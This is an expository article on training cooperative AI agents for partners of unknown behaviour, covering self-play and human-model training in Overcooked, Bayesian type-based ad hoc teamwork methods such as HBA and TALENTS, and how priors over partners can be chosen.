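# Training against diverse partners when the distribution of human behaviour is unknown: the Bayesian argument for robust policies

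## Cooperating with a partner whose behaviour is unknown

Human-AI coordination is the area of machine learning that studies artificial agents sharing a task with a person. A robot that helps to clear a table, or a program that controls one of two cooks in a video game, does best if it can anticipate what the person will do next. Its designer can rarely give it that knowledge, because people differ and nobody knows how common each way of acting is. Some designers therefore train the agent with many different artificial partners, in the hope that an agent able to work with all of them will also work with a stranger. The argument for this approach is Bayesian. Its first step is to work out what an agent should do if its designer knew how probable each kind of partner was, and its second is to determine how much of that answer still holds when the probabilities are unknown.

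A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action, or to a probability for each action. People have policies in this sense too, even if they could not write them down. The partner policy is the one the other player follows, whether that player is a person or a program. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict, and any problems between them come from a lack of skill or coordination.

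*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents who meet head-on and have to get past each other. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they block each other. Keeping left and keeping right are conventions, equally good ways to coordinate that work only if both players follow the same one. If passing earns each player 1 and blocking earns 0, then against a partner who keeps left 80 per cent of the time, keeping left earns 0.8 on average and keeping right earns 0.2. Keeping left is therefore the best response, the policy that earns the most against that partner. Against a partner who keeps left 20 per cent of the time, the best response is to keep right. The rules of the game are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot work out which side to take from the rules alone.

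### The partner as part of the environment

An agent in the corridor could treat its partner much like a door that is open four times out of five. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) make the general point that if every player but one has a fixed policy, those players become "part of the environment" for the remaining player.

The step is short enough to write out. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and the partner takes action b. Let σ(b | s) be the probability that the partner takes action b in state s. The agent then faces a one-player problem with the transition probabilities

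P(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the partner. Write J(π, σ) for the total reward that the pair can expect when the agent follows π and the partner follows σ. The best response to σ is the π that makes J(π, σ) largest, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can search for it.

Most partners also react to what happened earlier in the game, and the agent usually cannot see which policy its partner is following. Knott and colleagues allow for this by letting policies depend on the history of play and by treating the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state. The agent then has to infer what sort of partner it has from that partner's actions, which makes the problem harder to solve, though it is still a single-agent problem.

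All of this requires some σ to put into the simulation. Knott and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the agent should do given the game alone, since its optimal policy depends heavily on a human policy it does not control. The easiest partner to supply is a copy of the agent itself.

### Self-play in competition and in cooperation

Self-play, which trains an agent only with copies of itself, has produced programs that performed impressively against human experts at Go and in the video games Dota and StarCraft. Those games are competitive, which matters because in a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained on the podcast TalkRL that if a policy in such a game has a flaw, the opposing copy earns reward by exploiting it, so training finds the exploit and then repairs the flaw. To the extent that this process succeeds,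 it arrives at a minimax policy, one that does as well as possible against the most damaging opponent. If the policy secures a value v against that opponent, it secures at least v against every other, including a person who plays in a way that never came up in training.

An agent that expects the human to play optimally can receive less than it planned for in a cooperative game, but not in a competitive one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, then the human does the same, and the game ends. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst case and goes right, where it expects a reward of 3 because the human's best reply is to go left. The human mistakenly goes right, and the agent receives 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes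 left, expecting the human to go right and reach the highest reward in the tree, 8. The human mistakenly goes left, and the reward is 1, the lowest in the tree.

Whatever the exact numbers, a human mistake helps the agent in the competitive tree and hurts it in the cooperative one. In the first tree, 3 was the least that the human could leave the agent with at that point, so any other move had to leave it with more. In the second, 8 was the most the two could get, so any other move had to bring less. Assuming flawless play is therefore cautious in competition and risky in cooperation. The size of the risk depends on how likely the partner is to err. If the human errs with probability q, going left in the cooperative tree gives an average of 8 − 7q. If the right-hand branch gave 5 whatever the human did, going left would be better only if q were below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The agent cannot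 work out q from the rules of the game.

Self-play doesn't give an agent practice with a partner who departs from the plan either, since a well-trained copy carries out its half. Coordination can also fail when neither agent makes a mistake. Suppose two agents are trained in separate self-play runs on the corridor game, where a pair earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Each run is equally likely to settle on either side. Both agents earn 1 with their own copies, but in cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately, they earn 0.5 on average because half the time they have settled on different sides. Training doesn't prevent this, because each agent already earns the maximum reward with its copy. Other conventions can be much stranger. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, that learned to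 use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human would understand at once.

In many cooperative games, a partner that tries to make the agent fail has too much power, so training with one may not restore the competitive pressure. Shah noted that in the cooking game Carroll and colleagues built, such a partner can stand in front of the place where players deliver the food, and the agent then earns nothing whatever it does.

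### The Overcooked experiment

That cooking game, a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, has become a standard test of coordination. Two cooks move around a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving point. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is directly ahead. Games in the 2019 experiment lasted 400 steps, and a score of 200 meant ten soups.

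Carroll and colleagues used five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a better position for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must get round a loop without meeting head-on, as in the corridor problem. Forced Coordination removes the collisions, but neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient but unobvious plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

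To simulate human players, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing together and kept about 16 games per kitchen. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict a person's actions from recorded play. Half the recordings went into a human model for use in training, and the other half went into a second model, the human proxy, which played the part of the person in tests. Both models were crude and sometimes repeated one action forever, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model move at random. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the models scored well below an average human.

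Two of the agents learned without human data, one through self-play and the other through population-based training. In population-based training, a small group of agents, here three, train with one another while altered copies of the best replace the worst. A third, human-aware agent learned with the cloned human model built into its environment, as in the reduction above. In four of the five kitchens, it had to start in self-play and gradually switch to training with the model, because agents that met a competent human model from the start tended to leave the cooking to it. For comparison, the researchers also tested the cloned model itself as a player, and a "gold standard" agent that had trained directly with the human proxy.

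The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the human proxy they did far worse, and struggled to match even the cloned model. The human-aware agent scored much higher, closer to the gold standard. The proxy's clumsiness cannot explain the whole drop, since the gold standard agent had the same partner and still scored far higher than the self-play agents. The failures were often easy to recognise. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and would wait there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

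A model of the partner helped only if it was good enough. In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested planning programs, which search ahead for the best sequence of moves. When paired with the proxy, a planner did badly if it assumed an optimal partner and well if it had the exact proxy model. If it had the other cloned model, it got stuck in loops, partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from both players to keep the computation manageable.

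### Results with people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test the agents and paired each person with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in a hundred).

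That figure excludes 41 games in which the recording was broken or the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. The appendix to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) repeats the analysis with those games included, and the advantage over self-play then falls just short of significance (p = 0.06). The exclusion is defensible in a study of cooperation, but it removes a kind of behaviour that an agent released to the public would certainly meet.

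Carroll and colleagues suspected that the effect shrank because people adapt. A participant could learn an agent's odd habits during a game and work round them, which the cloned proxy could not do, and self-play agents had the most such habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) finds another flaw in cloned models, which in their own games do not cover the full range of ways people divided the cooking and the deliveries in the recorded games. A trained copy of the agent is an even worse substitute for a person. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), self-play models predicted real human moves in three Overcooked kitchens no better than random guessing. Strouse and colleagues reproduced the basic ranking in simulation using their own recordings, with an agent trained with a cloned human again outscoring a self-play agent when both played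 with a human proxy.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their 2019 result. A cloned human acts more randomly than a trained agent, so training with one exposes the agent to a wider variety of situations. This variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to a human, may have helped. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also have produced more robust agents, and it had not. That was weak evidence, since the population had only three agents.

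Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the idea directly. They trained ten self-play agents in each of the five kitchens and measured their scores in cross-play. They then trained ten more in self-play, but started the training games from situations recorded when separately trained agents played together. No two agents trained together, so they could not form a shared convention.

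| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: score with own copy | Ordinary self-play: cross-play score | Varied starting situations: cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Two of the five kitchens showed almost no loss even without varied starts. In the other three, varied starts recovered most of the loss. Gessler and colleagues concluded that failures in Overcooked come largely from agents meeting situations they have never seen, and much less from clashing conventions. They paired only artificial agents, so the result does not establish what went wrong with people. It does weaken Overcooked as evidence that an agent needs experience of different *partners*, since a designer can supply different situations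 more easily.

The same researchers then built a harder version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which players hold different information and have to interpret each other's behaviour. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their own copies and 36 in cross-play, and varied starts raised the cross-play score only to 112. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, have since closed most of that gap. They asked large language models to write a policy as a computer program that would coordinate with independently made partners, and let them test it only against itself. In the same kitchen, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with their own copies and 196 in cross-play. Feedback from self-play evidently does not by itself prevent coordination with unfamiliar partners. Coordination suffers when a learner has no reason to prefer one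 high-scoring solution to another, and the language models had been told to suit unfamiliar partners and had a great deal of prior knowledge to draw on. No human took part in those Overcooked tests.

### From one partner to many

Training an agent with a cloned human model instead of a copy of itself makes the assumed partner more realistic, but the agent still trains with only one partner. Knott and colleagues observe that training with one human model gives an agent no incentive to cope with the differences between people. On TalkRL, Shah pointed out that people vary far more than simulated agents do, and that even one person's play changes from game to game as the person learns. Shah predicted that an agent able to practise for a million games with a reasonably diverse set of people would coordinate well with humans, but nobody can collect that much human play. Carroll and colleagues had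 already proposed training with several human models instead, each of which could be inaccurate as long as together they covered the range of possible human behaviour.

The proposal argues that an agent's best policy depends on its partner's policy, and the designer does not know how human policies are distributed. The designer should therefore train the agent with many different partners, looking for a policy that does well across them.

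## Choosing a policy when the distribution of partners is known

Suppose that the designer does know how common each way of acting is. Let β(σ) be the probability that the agent's next partner follows the policy σ. This distribution is the prior, which the agent holds before it observes any play. An agent that follows π can then expect a reward of

U(π, β) = Σ β(σ) · J(π, σ),

where the sum runs over all the partner policies that β covers, and J(π, σ) is again the total reward that π can expect with σ. The Bayesian answer is to choose the π that makes U(π, β) largest.

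That policy need not be the best response to any single partner. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also stop and let the other person pass, for a reward of 0.6. If the partner is certain to keep left, the agent earns 1 by keeping left and only 0.6 by stopping. If the partner is equally likely to keep left or right, choosing either side earns 0.5 on average, so stopping is best.

### Why the best policy usually has memory

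Most tasks last longer than one move, so the agent can learn about its partner along the way. For example, in each round of a ten-round game, both players might choose left or right at the same time, earn 1 if they match, and then see what the other chose. The partner either always chooses left or always chooses right, each with a prior probability of 1/2.

A policy without memory chooses left with the same probability p in every round. Its expected number of matches is 10p with one kind of partner and 10(1 − p) with the other, which averages 5 for any p. An adaptive policy guesses in the first round and then copies what the partner did. It averages half a match from the guess and gets nine from the remaining rounds, or 9.5 in total. An agent that knew the partner's habit from the start would get 10, only half a match more.

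A policy without memory has the same expected score with this partner as with one who tosses a coin every round. Every policy would average 5 with the coin-tosser, because memory would be useless. Memory helps here because the partner's habit stays the same, so the adaptive rule, which is still a single policy, can use one observation in all the later rounds.

In a game of N rounds, the policy without memory falls N/2 matches short of an agent that knows the habit, while the adaptive policy falls half a match short however large N is. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) proved more generally, in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, that an agent that doesn't know its user's type and acts only on the current state loses an arbitrarily large amount of reward in some problems. They also bounded the loss of an agent that estimates the type and plays the best response to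 its estimate. This loss approaches zero as the estimate approaches the true type, provided that similar types behave similarly and want similar things.

An agent can learn to make this inference through training, without anyone programming it. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a neural network only to maximise its average reward over a distribution of simulated Overcooked partners. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. With new partners, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, outscored both a network with no memory and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. The researchers could estimate a partner's speeds from the recurrent network's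 internal state, with accuracy no better than chance at the start of a game but improving as play went on. The estimates were much less accurate for an agent that couldn't choose its partner's job, and so had less use for the information.

Inferring a partner's behaviour helps little if the best response to every partner is much the same. How much the best response varies seems to depend on the *Overcooked* kitchen. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports the scores that members of a varied artificial population achieved with one another. The scores formed distinct clusters in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which suggests separate styles of play, but were more uniform in the other three standard kitchens.

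### Updating the belief during play

Real partners are less regular than the one in the matching game. Suppose that each partner departs from their habit in 20 per cent of rounds, at random. One observation no longer settles the matter, and the agent needs Bayes' rule. After a history of play h, the probability that the partner follows σ is the posterior

β(σ | h) = β(σ) · L(h | σ) / Σ β(σ′) · L(h | σ′),

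where L(h | σ) is the product of the probabilities that σ gives to each of the partner's actions in h. If the two habits start out equally likely and the partner goes left once, the posterior for the left habit is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The table also gives the figures for an agent that starts with a probability of only 0.1 on the left habit.

| Partner's moves so far | Belief in left habit, prior 0.5 | Belief in left habit, prior 0.1 |
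|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Left, left | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A partner with the left habit is four times as likely to move left as a partner without it, so each move to the left multiplies the odds on that habit by four, and each move to the right divides them by four. A prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. One move to the left raises them to 4 to 9, and a second raises them to 16 to 9, so the agent changes sides. A partner with the left habit opens with two moves to the left 64 per cent of the time.

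The poor prior has a limited effect in this game. Over ten rounds, an agent that knew the partner's habit would expect 8 matches. One that starts from even odds and always plays the more probable side expects 7.2, and one without memory averages 5. If the partner has the left habit and the agent gave it a probability of only 0.1, the agent expects 5.8, about 1.4 fewer than with even odds. Even in an endless game, the total loss from the mistaken prior would be only 1.5 matches.

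### Type-based reasoning in ad hoc teamwork

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork turned this reasoning into working programs. Their field studies cooperation between agents that have never met and have agreed nothing in advance. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken and a formal definition by Peter Stone and colleagues in 2010. In one common approach, the agent starts with a list of types, each a complete policy that a teammate might follow, and works out during play which type its teammate is.

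Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first published a general method called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) in 2013, and gave the full account in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). HBA combines John Harsanyi's use of types to represent what one player doesn't know about another with Richard Bellman's method of valuing an action by its immediate reward plus the best that can follow. An expert gives HBA the list of types and a prior. After every move, HBA computes the posterior, uses it to average the long-run payoff of each of its own actions over the types, and takes the action with the highest average.

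To simplify planning, HBA looks ahead using its current beliefs about its partner, as though it would learn nothing more. It therefore never makes a move to find out what sort of partner it has, whereas a policy that maximised U(π, β) sometimes would. For instance, a cook following such a policy might leave a finished soup in the pot for a moment to see whether the partner fetches it.

At a public science exhibition in 2012, 427 visitors each played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a rival program that learned how often people chose each action. The game was either the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, or Rock-Paper-Scissors. HBA used only a few simple types, such as "copy the opponent's last move". Its average payoff was about the same as its rival's in both games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, over 28 per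 cent of HBA's games reached mutual cooperation in at least half of the last ten rounds, and none of the rival's did. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA won 54 per cent of the time and the rival 44 per cent. Neither is a common-payoff game, so the experiment is better evidence that a short list of types can capture human habits quickly than that HBA would be a good teammate.

### When evidence cannot correct the prior

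Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) proved in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* that HBA's predictions of the partner's play eventually become correct if the partner's type never changes and the prior gives a positive probability to every type the partner could have. HBA may still never identify the type, because two types can act alike in every situation the game reaches.

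An agent with a poor prior may not learn its partner's habit before the game ends. In a two-round matching game, an agent that initially assigns probability 0.1 to the true habit plays the wrong side both times, because one observation is not enough to change its choice. Its expected number of matches is 0.4, compared with 1.18 for an agent with an even prior and 1.6 for one that knows the habit. In a one-round game, the agent acts before it has any evidence, so its choice depends on the prior alone.

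A prior of zero is worse, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the evidence, so the posterior is always zero too. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give the example of a partner who alternates left, right, left, right, while the only type on the agent's list alternates right, left, right, left. The agent tries to match its partner and fails in every round. A wrong list can still work if its types predict well at the moments that decide the outcome. If the list instead holds "always right" and "left, right, right", both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict a move to the right in the second round, so the agent matches its partner by the second round.

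One remedy is to add a learning program to the list as an extra type. The program builds a model of the partner from scratch, and its probability rises as the model improves. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) adds a statistical test during play to check whether a type is consistent with what the partner has done. The posterior alone does not show this, because it only compares the types on the list with one another.

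Early moves can also have lasting effects even when the agent soon learns the other player's true type. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, ran HBA in 78 repeated games with two actions per player. They gave it ten possible types for the other player, always including the true one, and compared ten ways of setting the prior. HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20, but the choice of prior still made a significant difference to its payoffs in games of 100 and even 10,000 rounds. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, which changed the rest of the game. For example, some types followed a joint plan until HBA departed from it once, then played defensively for the rest of the game. Planning further ahead sometimes allowed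 HBA to recover from a bad start, but in other cases it made the prior matter more.

### Partners who change their strategy

People also break the assumption that a partner has one fixed type. HBA's estimates at the exhibition suggest that visitors changed strategy about every five rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and every two and a half in Rock-Paper-Scissors. An ordinary posterior handles these changes badly because once a partner takes an action that a type would never take, that type's probability falls to zero permanently, even if the partner later adopts its strategy.

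Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's solution was to add the probabilities of the partner's actions under each type, with more weight on recent actions, instead of multiplying them. No type is then permanently ruled out, but the agent can no longer become certain of the partner's type. Suppose a partner always chooses A, and the list of types contains "always A" and "A half the time". Multiplication moves the belief in "always A" towards 1, while an unweighted sum leaves it at 2/3 however long the game lasts.

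### Agents that infer a strategy in Overcooked

Several research groups have since built agents that adapt to their partner in this way in Overcooked and have tested them with people. The earlier agents used very coarse types. In *PECAN*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier that uses recordings of previous games with a partner to rate their skill as low, medium or high. The rating stays fixed during each game, so it only roughly resembles a Bayesian posterior. Replacing it with a random one lowered the agent's score with a model trained to imitate human play. With 15 human players, PECAN outscored every rival, although most of the rivals' scores came from an earlier study.

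In *Beyond Single Stationary Policies*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) defined a partner's type by what the partner is currently doing: putting onions in pots, delivering soup, doing both, or something else. They trained a separate agent to work with each type. Their program, Collaborative Bayesian Policy Reuse, applies Bayes' rule to the partner's most recent actions and switches to the agent most likely to do better than average. They tested it with 25 volunteers divided among four kitchens. It scored significantly higher than the three alternatives in most comparisons, but the evidence is weak because each kitchen had only about six people.

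Their simulations also show how much performance can drop when the list omits a type of partner. The "something else" type was a partner who moved at random. With this type and three specific tasks on the list, the program averaged 669 with low-skilled partners. When the researchers removed the random type, the average fell to 40. With highly skilled partners it fell only from 648 to 623, presumably because those partners were nearly always doing one of the listed tasks.

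Both programs relied on types that people had written down. TALENTS instead learns types from recorded games between artificial agents. Li, Shi and colleagues presented it briefly in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes the full design. The researchers trained a network to compress a stretch of an agent's play into a short list of numbers and predict the agent's next actions from them. Stretches of play with similar numbers formed clusters, and each cluster became a type. Because the network can also generate actions, the researchers used it to create practice partners of every type, and the cooperating agent learned a response to each.

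In a game with a stranger, each type predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS multiplies each type's weight by the probability it gave to the action the partner took, raised to a power that sets the speed of learning. If the power is 1, this is Bayes' rule. TALENTS then takes a small fraction of the total weight and shares it equally among all the types, so that no type's weight falls to zero.

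In the matching game, suppose a partner who errs 20 per cent of the time goes left ten times in a row. Without this sharing, the odds on the left habit reach about a million to one, and if the partner then switches habits, it takes ten moves to the right to bring the odds back to even. If the agent shares out 10 per cent of the weight after every move, its belief in the left habit never rises above about 0.93, and two moves to the right make the right habit more probable. The researchers ran a similar test in Overcooked by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step stayed committed to the first partner's strategy and scored lower in the second half.

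TALENTS averaged 431 points with unfamiliar artificial partners in four kitchens. GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but does not identify their type, averaged 323, and an agent trained directly with the original population averaged 195. The exception was a kitchen with a strict division of labour, where TALENTS scored 28 and the simplest agent scored 70. The researchers suspect that TALENTS trained too much there with partners who did not do their share, and so earned too little reward to learn from.

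They then recruited 119 people online, each of whom played one four-minute round with each of the three agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents (p = 0.003 for the overall difference between agents). People also rated it more fluent and more trustworthy than the agent trained with the original population. The researchers slowed all three agents to human speed, so quick reactions do not explain the result. But the comparison does not isolate the value of inference, because TALENTS also trained with different partners than the other agents did.

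Another experiment comes closer to isolating it. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that predicts what its human partner will do next and chooses its action accordingly. For example, if it predicts that the person will deliver a finished soup, it starts on the onions for the next one. In all five kitchens, the full agent earned more on average with people than a version that made no predictions, although not every difference was statistically significant.

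A person's type is harder to infer than an artificial partner's because Bayes' rule needs the probability of each action under each type, and a person of a given type may act in many ways. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tried to infer a partner's abilities, which would carry over from one task to the next. Their program simulates the task with different sets of abilities for the partner and selects the set whose simulation is closest to what happened. The first version simulated one optimal plan for each set of abilities. It worked well with simulated partners in a household task but poorly on 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, who often did not follow the optimal plan. Comparing people's actions with a varied set of plans improved the estimates substantially. The study used recorded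 games, so it did not test whether better estimates lead to better teamwork.

HBA at the exhibition, Collaborative Bayesian Policy Reuse and TALENTS all began by giving every type on their lists the same weight. Their designers had no measurements of how common each type is among people.

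## What it can mean to have no prior over partners

A designer without measurements can start by giving every type the same weight, but those weights are still a prior, and the agent acts on them until it has seen enough to revise them. A designer who claims to have no prior over partners could mean that all partner policies are equally probable, that the prior should be as spread out as the known facts allow, that many priors are acceptable and none is better than the rest, or that probabilities do not apply at all. These positions can lead to different agents.

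### Equal probabilities depend on the list of cases

The oldest rule for assigning probabilities without evidence is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities if there is no known reason to expect one more than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, although he thought it led to contradictions as it stood. It works well in simple cases. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where a guess has a 1/3 chance of being right. Defenders of the principle argue that unequal probabilities would imply knowledge that the person assigning them doesn't have.

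In the corridor game, the principle gives a probability of 1/2 to a partner who keeps left and 1/2 to one who keeps right. But a partner who keeps right might move over early, on first seeing the agent, or late, at the last moment. If the designer lists the cases as left, early right and late right, the principle gives each a probability of 1/3, and the probability of keeping right rises to 2/3 even though the designer has learned nothing new about people.

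This change alters what the agent should do. At even odds, its best choice was to stop and let the partner pass, for a reward of 0.6. If the partner keeps right with probability 2/3, keeping right earns 0.67, which is better than stopping.

Keynes found the same problem with a book whose cover nobody has seen, an example Norton works through in *Problems for Probability*. With no reason to expect red more than not-red, red has a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, and the three add up to more than 1. Norton points out that applying the principle only to the most finely divided list of cases does not fix this, because colours form a continuous range, which has no finest division. The times at which a partner might step to the right also have no finest division.

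Using a measurable quantity doesn't remove the choice. Suppose a designer knows only that a partner needs between 10 and 30 time steps to prepare an ingredient. If equal ranges of time are equally probable, the partner takes more than 20 steps with probability 1/2. But the designer could also describe the partner by speed, which lies between 1/30 and 1/10 of an ingredient per step. If equal ranges of speed are equally probable, the probability is 1/4, because partners who take more than 20 steps occupy only a quarter of that range.

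In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected the principle, arguing that it is far too general and leads to contradictions even in its original meaning. The principle is safer where there is a positive reason to treat the cases alike, as with a well-made die. The rules of the corridor game are symmetrical too, but we can't infer from them how often people keep left.

### Random seeds as a prior

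Designers often create training partners by running the same learning program many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the program's random choices. Sampling the seeds uniformly applies the principle of indifference to seeds, but the resulting prior over partners' behaviour need not be uniform. If 90 per cent of seeds produce a partner who keeps left, the designer has given that convention a prior probability of 0.9. Running more seeds tends to bring the share of such partners closer to 0.9 without changing the prior.

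An agent trained with these partners for a single meeting in the corridor learns to keep left and earns 0.9 on average in training. If half the people it later meets keep right, it earns only 0.5 on average, less than it would have earned by stopping. The 0.9 came from the learning program, and a different network or learning rate might have produced another figure.

The designer could instead group the trained partners by convention and give each group the same weight, which would bring the prior on left back to 1/2. This replaces indifference over seeds with indifference over conventions, and the designer has to decide which differences in behaviour make two conventions distinct. If early right and late right count as separate conventions, the prior on left is 1/3.

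The damage is smaller in a longer game. In the ten-round matching game with partners who never change their habit, an agent with memory, trained for the 0.9 prior, guesses left in the first round and then copies its partner. It scores 10 with a partner who always goes left and 9 with one who always goes right.

### Spreading the probability as widely as the facts allow

A designer usually knows something about people, even if it is only an average. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for turning such knowledge into a prior. Among all the distributions that agree with the known facts, Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, recommends the one with the greatest entropy,

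H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of case i. Entropy is zero when one case is certain, and over a finite list it is greatest when all the cases are equally probable. With no facts to take into account, the rule therefore gives the same answer as the principle of indifference.

Suppose there are three types of cook, who make none, half or all of a team's deliveries, and that the average share in the population is 70 per cent. Many distributions fit that average. The one with the greatest entropy gives the three types probabilities of about 0.15, 0.29 and 0.55, and its entropy is 0.97 (using natural logarithms). A population in which 30 per cent make no deliveries and 70 per cent make all of them also fits, but its entropy is only 0.61. It also excludes cooks who make half the deliveries, although the average gives no reason to exclude them.

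Jaynes argued that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and the rule gives them a single answer that doesn't depend on their opinions. It can only use "testable" information, meaning that there is a definite way to check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, it can use an average share of deliveries but not a remark that people are usually helpful. Jaynes also warned that the resulting predictions are reliable only when the distribution is sharply peaked. A probability of 0.55 on one type of cook is a weak basis for predicting what the next cook will do.

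The main objection is that the rule still depends on how the designer describes the cases. Jaynes acknowledged that for continuous quantities the resulting prior depends on the choice of parameter. To fix this, he proposed a further requirement that the designer find changes that turn the problem into an equivalent one and choose a prior that stays the same under them.

In the corridor, one such change is to swap left and right. If the designer's information is the same in the mirror image, each side must have a probability of 1/2, however finely the designer divides it, because every way of keeping right has a counterpart on the left. The requirement also helps with the partner's speed. If the unit of measurement should make no difference, ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally probable. If the partner takes between 10 and 30 steps, the probability of more than 20 is then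 0.37, whether the designer measures time or speed.

The method requires the designer's knowledge about people to be symmetric. A designer who has heard that local pedestrians tend to keep right can no longer treat keeping left and keeping right as equivalent. Many conventions also have no mirror image. In Counter Circuit, for example, one pair of cooks might pass onions across the counter while another carries them round it, and no relabelling of the kitchen turns one plan into the other.

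### Equal weight on every possible policy

A designer who wanted to leave nothing out might give the same probability to every possible partner policy. An agent with this prior could never learn anything about what its partner will do next.

In a two-round version of the matching game, a deterministic policy for the partner fixes one action at the start and one after each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. These five choices between left and right give 2⁵ = 32 possible policies. If the partner goes left first, 16 of them remain. Whatever the agent did in the first round, 8 of those 16 go left next and 8 go right.

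The same happens in any game of limited length. Suppose the partner chooses among k actions at each of n possible histories, so that there are kⁿ deterministic policies. After the agent has seen t actions, kⁿ⁻ᵗ policies still fit. The next history is always a new one, because histories only get longer, and each action is the next move in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ of the remaining policies. The probability of any particular action is therefore

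kⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ / kⁿ⁻ᵗ = 1/k,

whatever the partner has done so far.

In the ten-round matching game, there are 349,525 histories at which the partner might have to act, and so 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ possible policies. Under a prior that gives all of them equal weight, the partner is indistinguishable from one who tosses a coin every round, so remembering past rounds doesn't help and every rule averages 5 matches. In Overcooked, the best response to this prior is the best response to a partner who moves at random, so the agent would do as much of the work as it could alone.

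Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a similar proof for programs that learn to label new examples from old ones. If all ways of labelling the examples are equally probable, no program can expect to do better than random guessing on unseen examples. They add that someone who assumed this about the colour of the sky would think green as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. The proof also applies to a partner whose action depends only on the current state of the game. Under the same assumption, the agent can learn what the partner does in a state it has already seen, but cannot infer from this what the partner will do in any other state.

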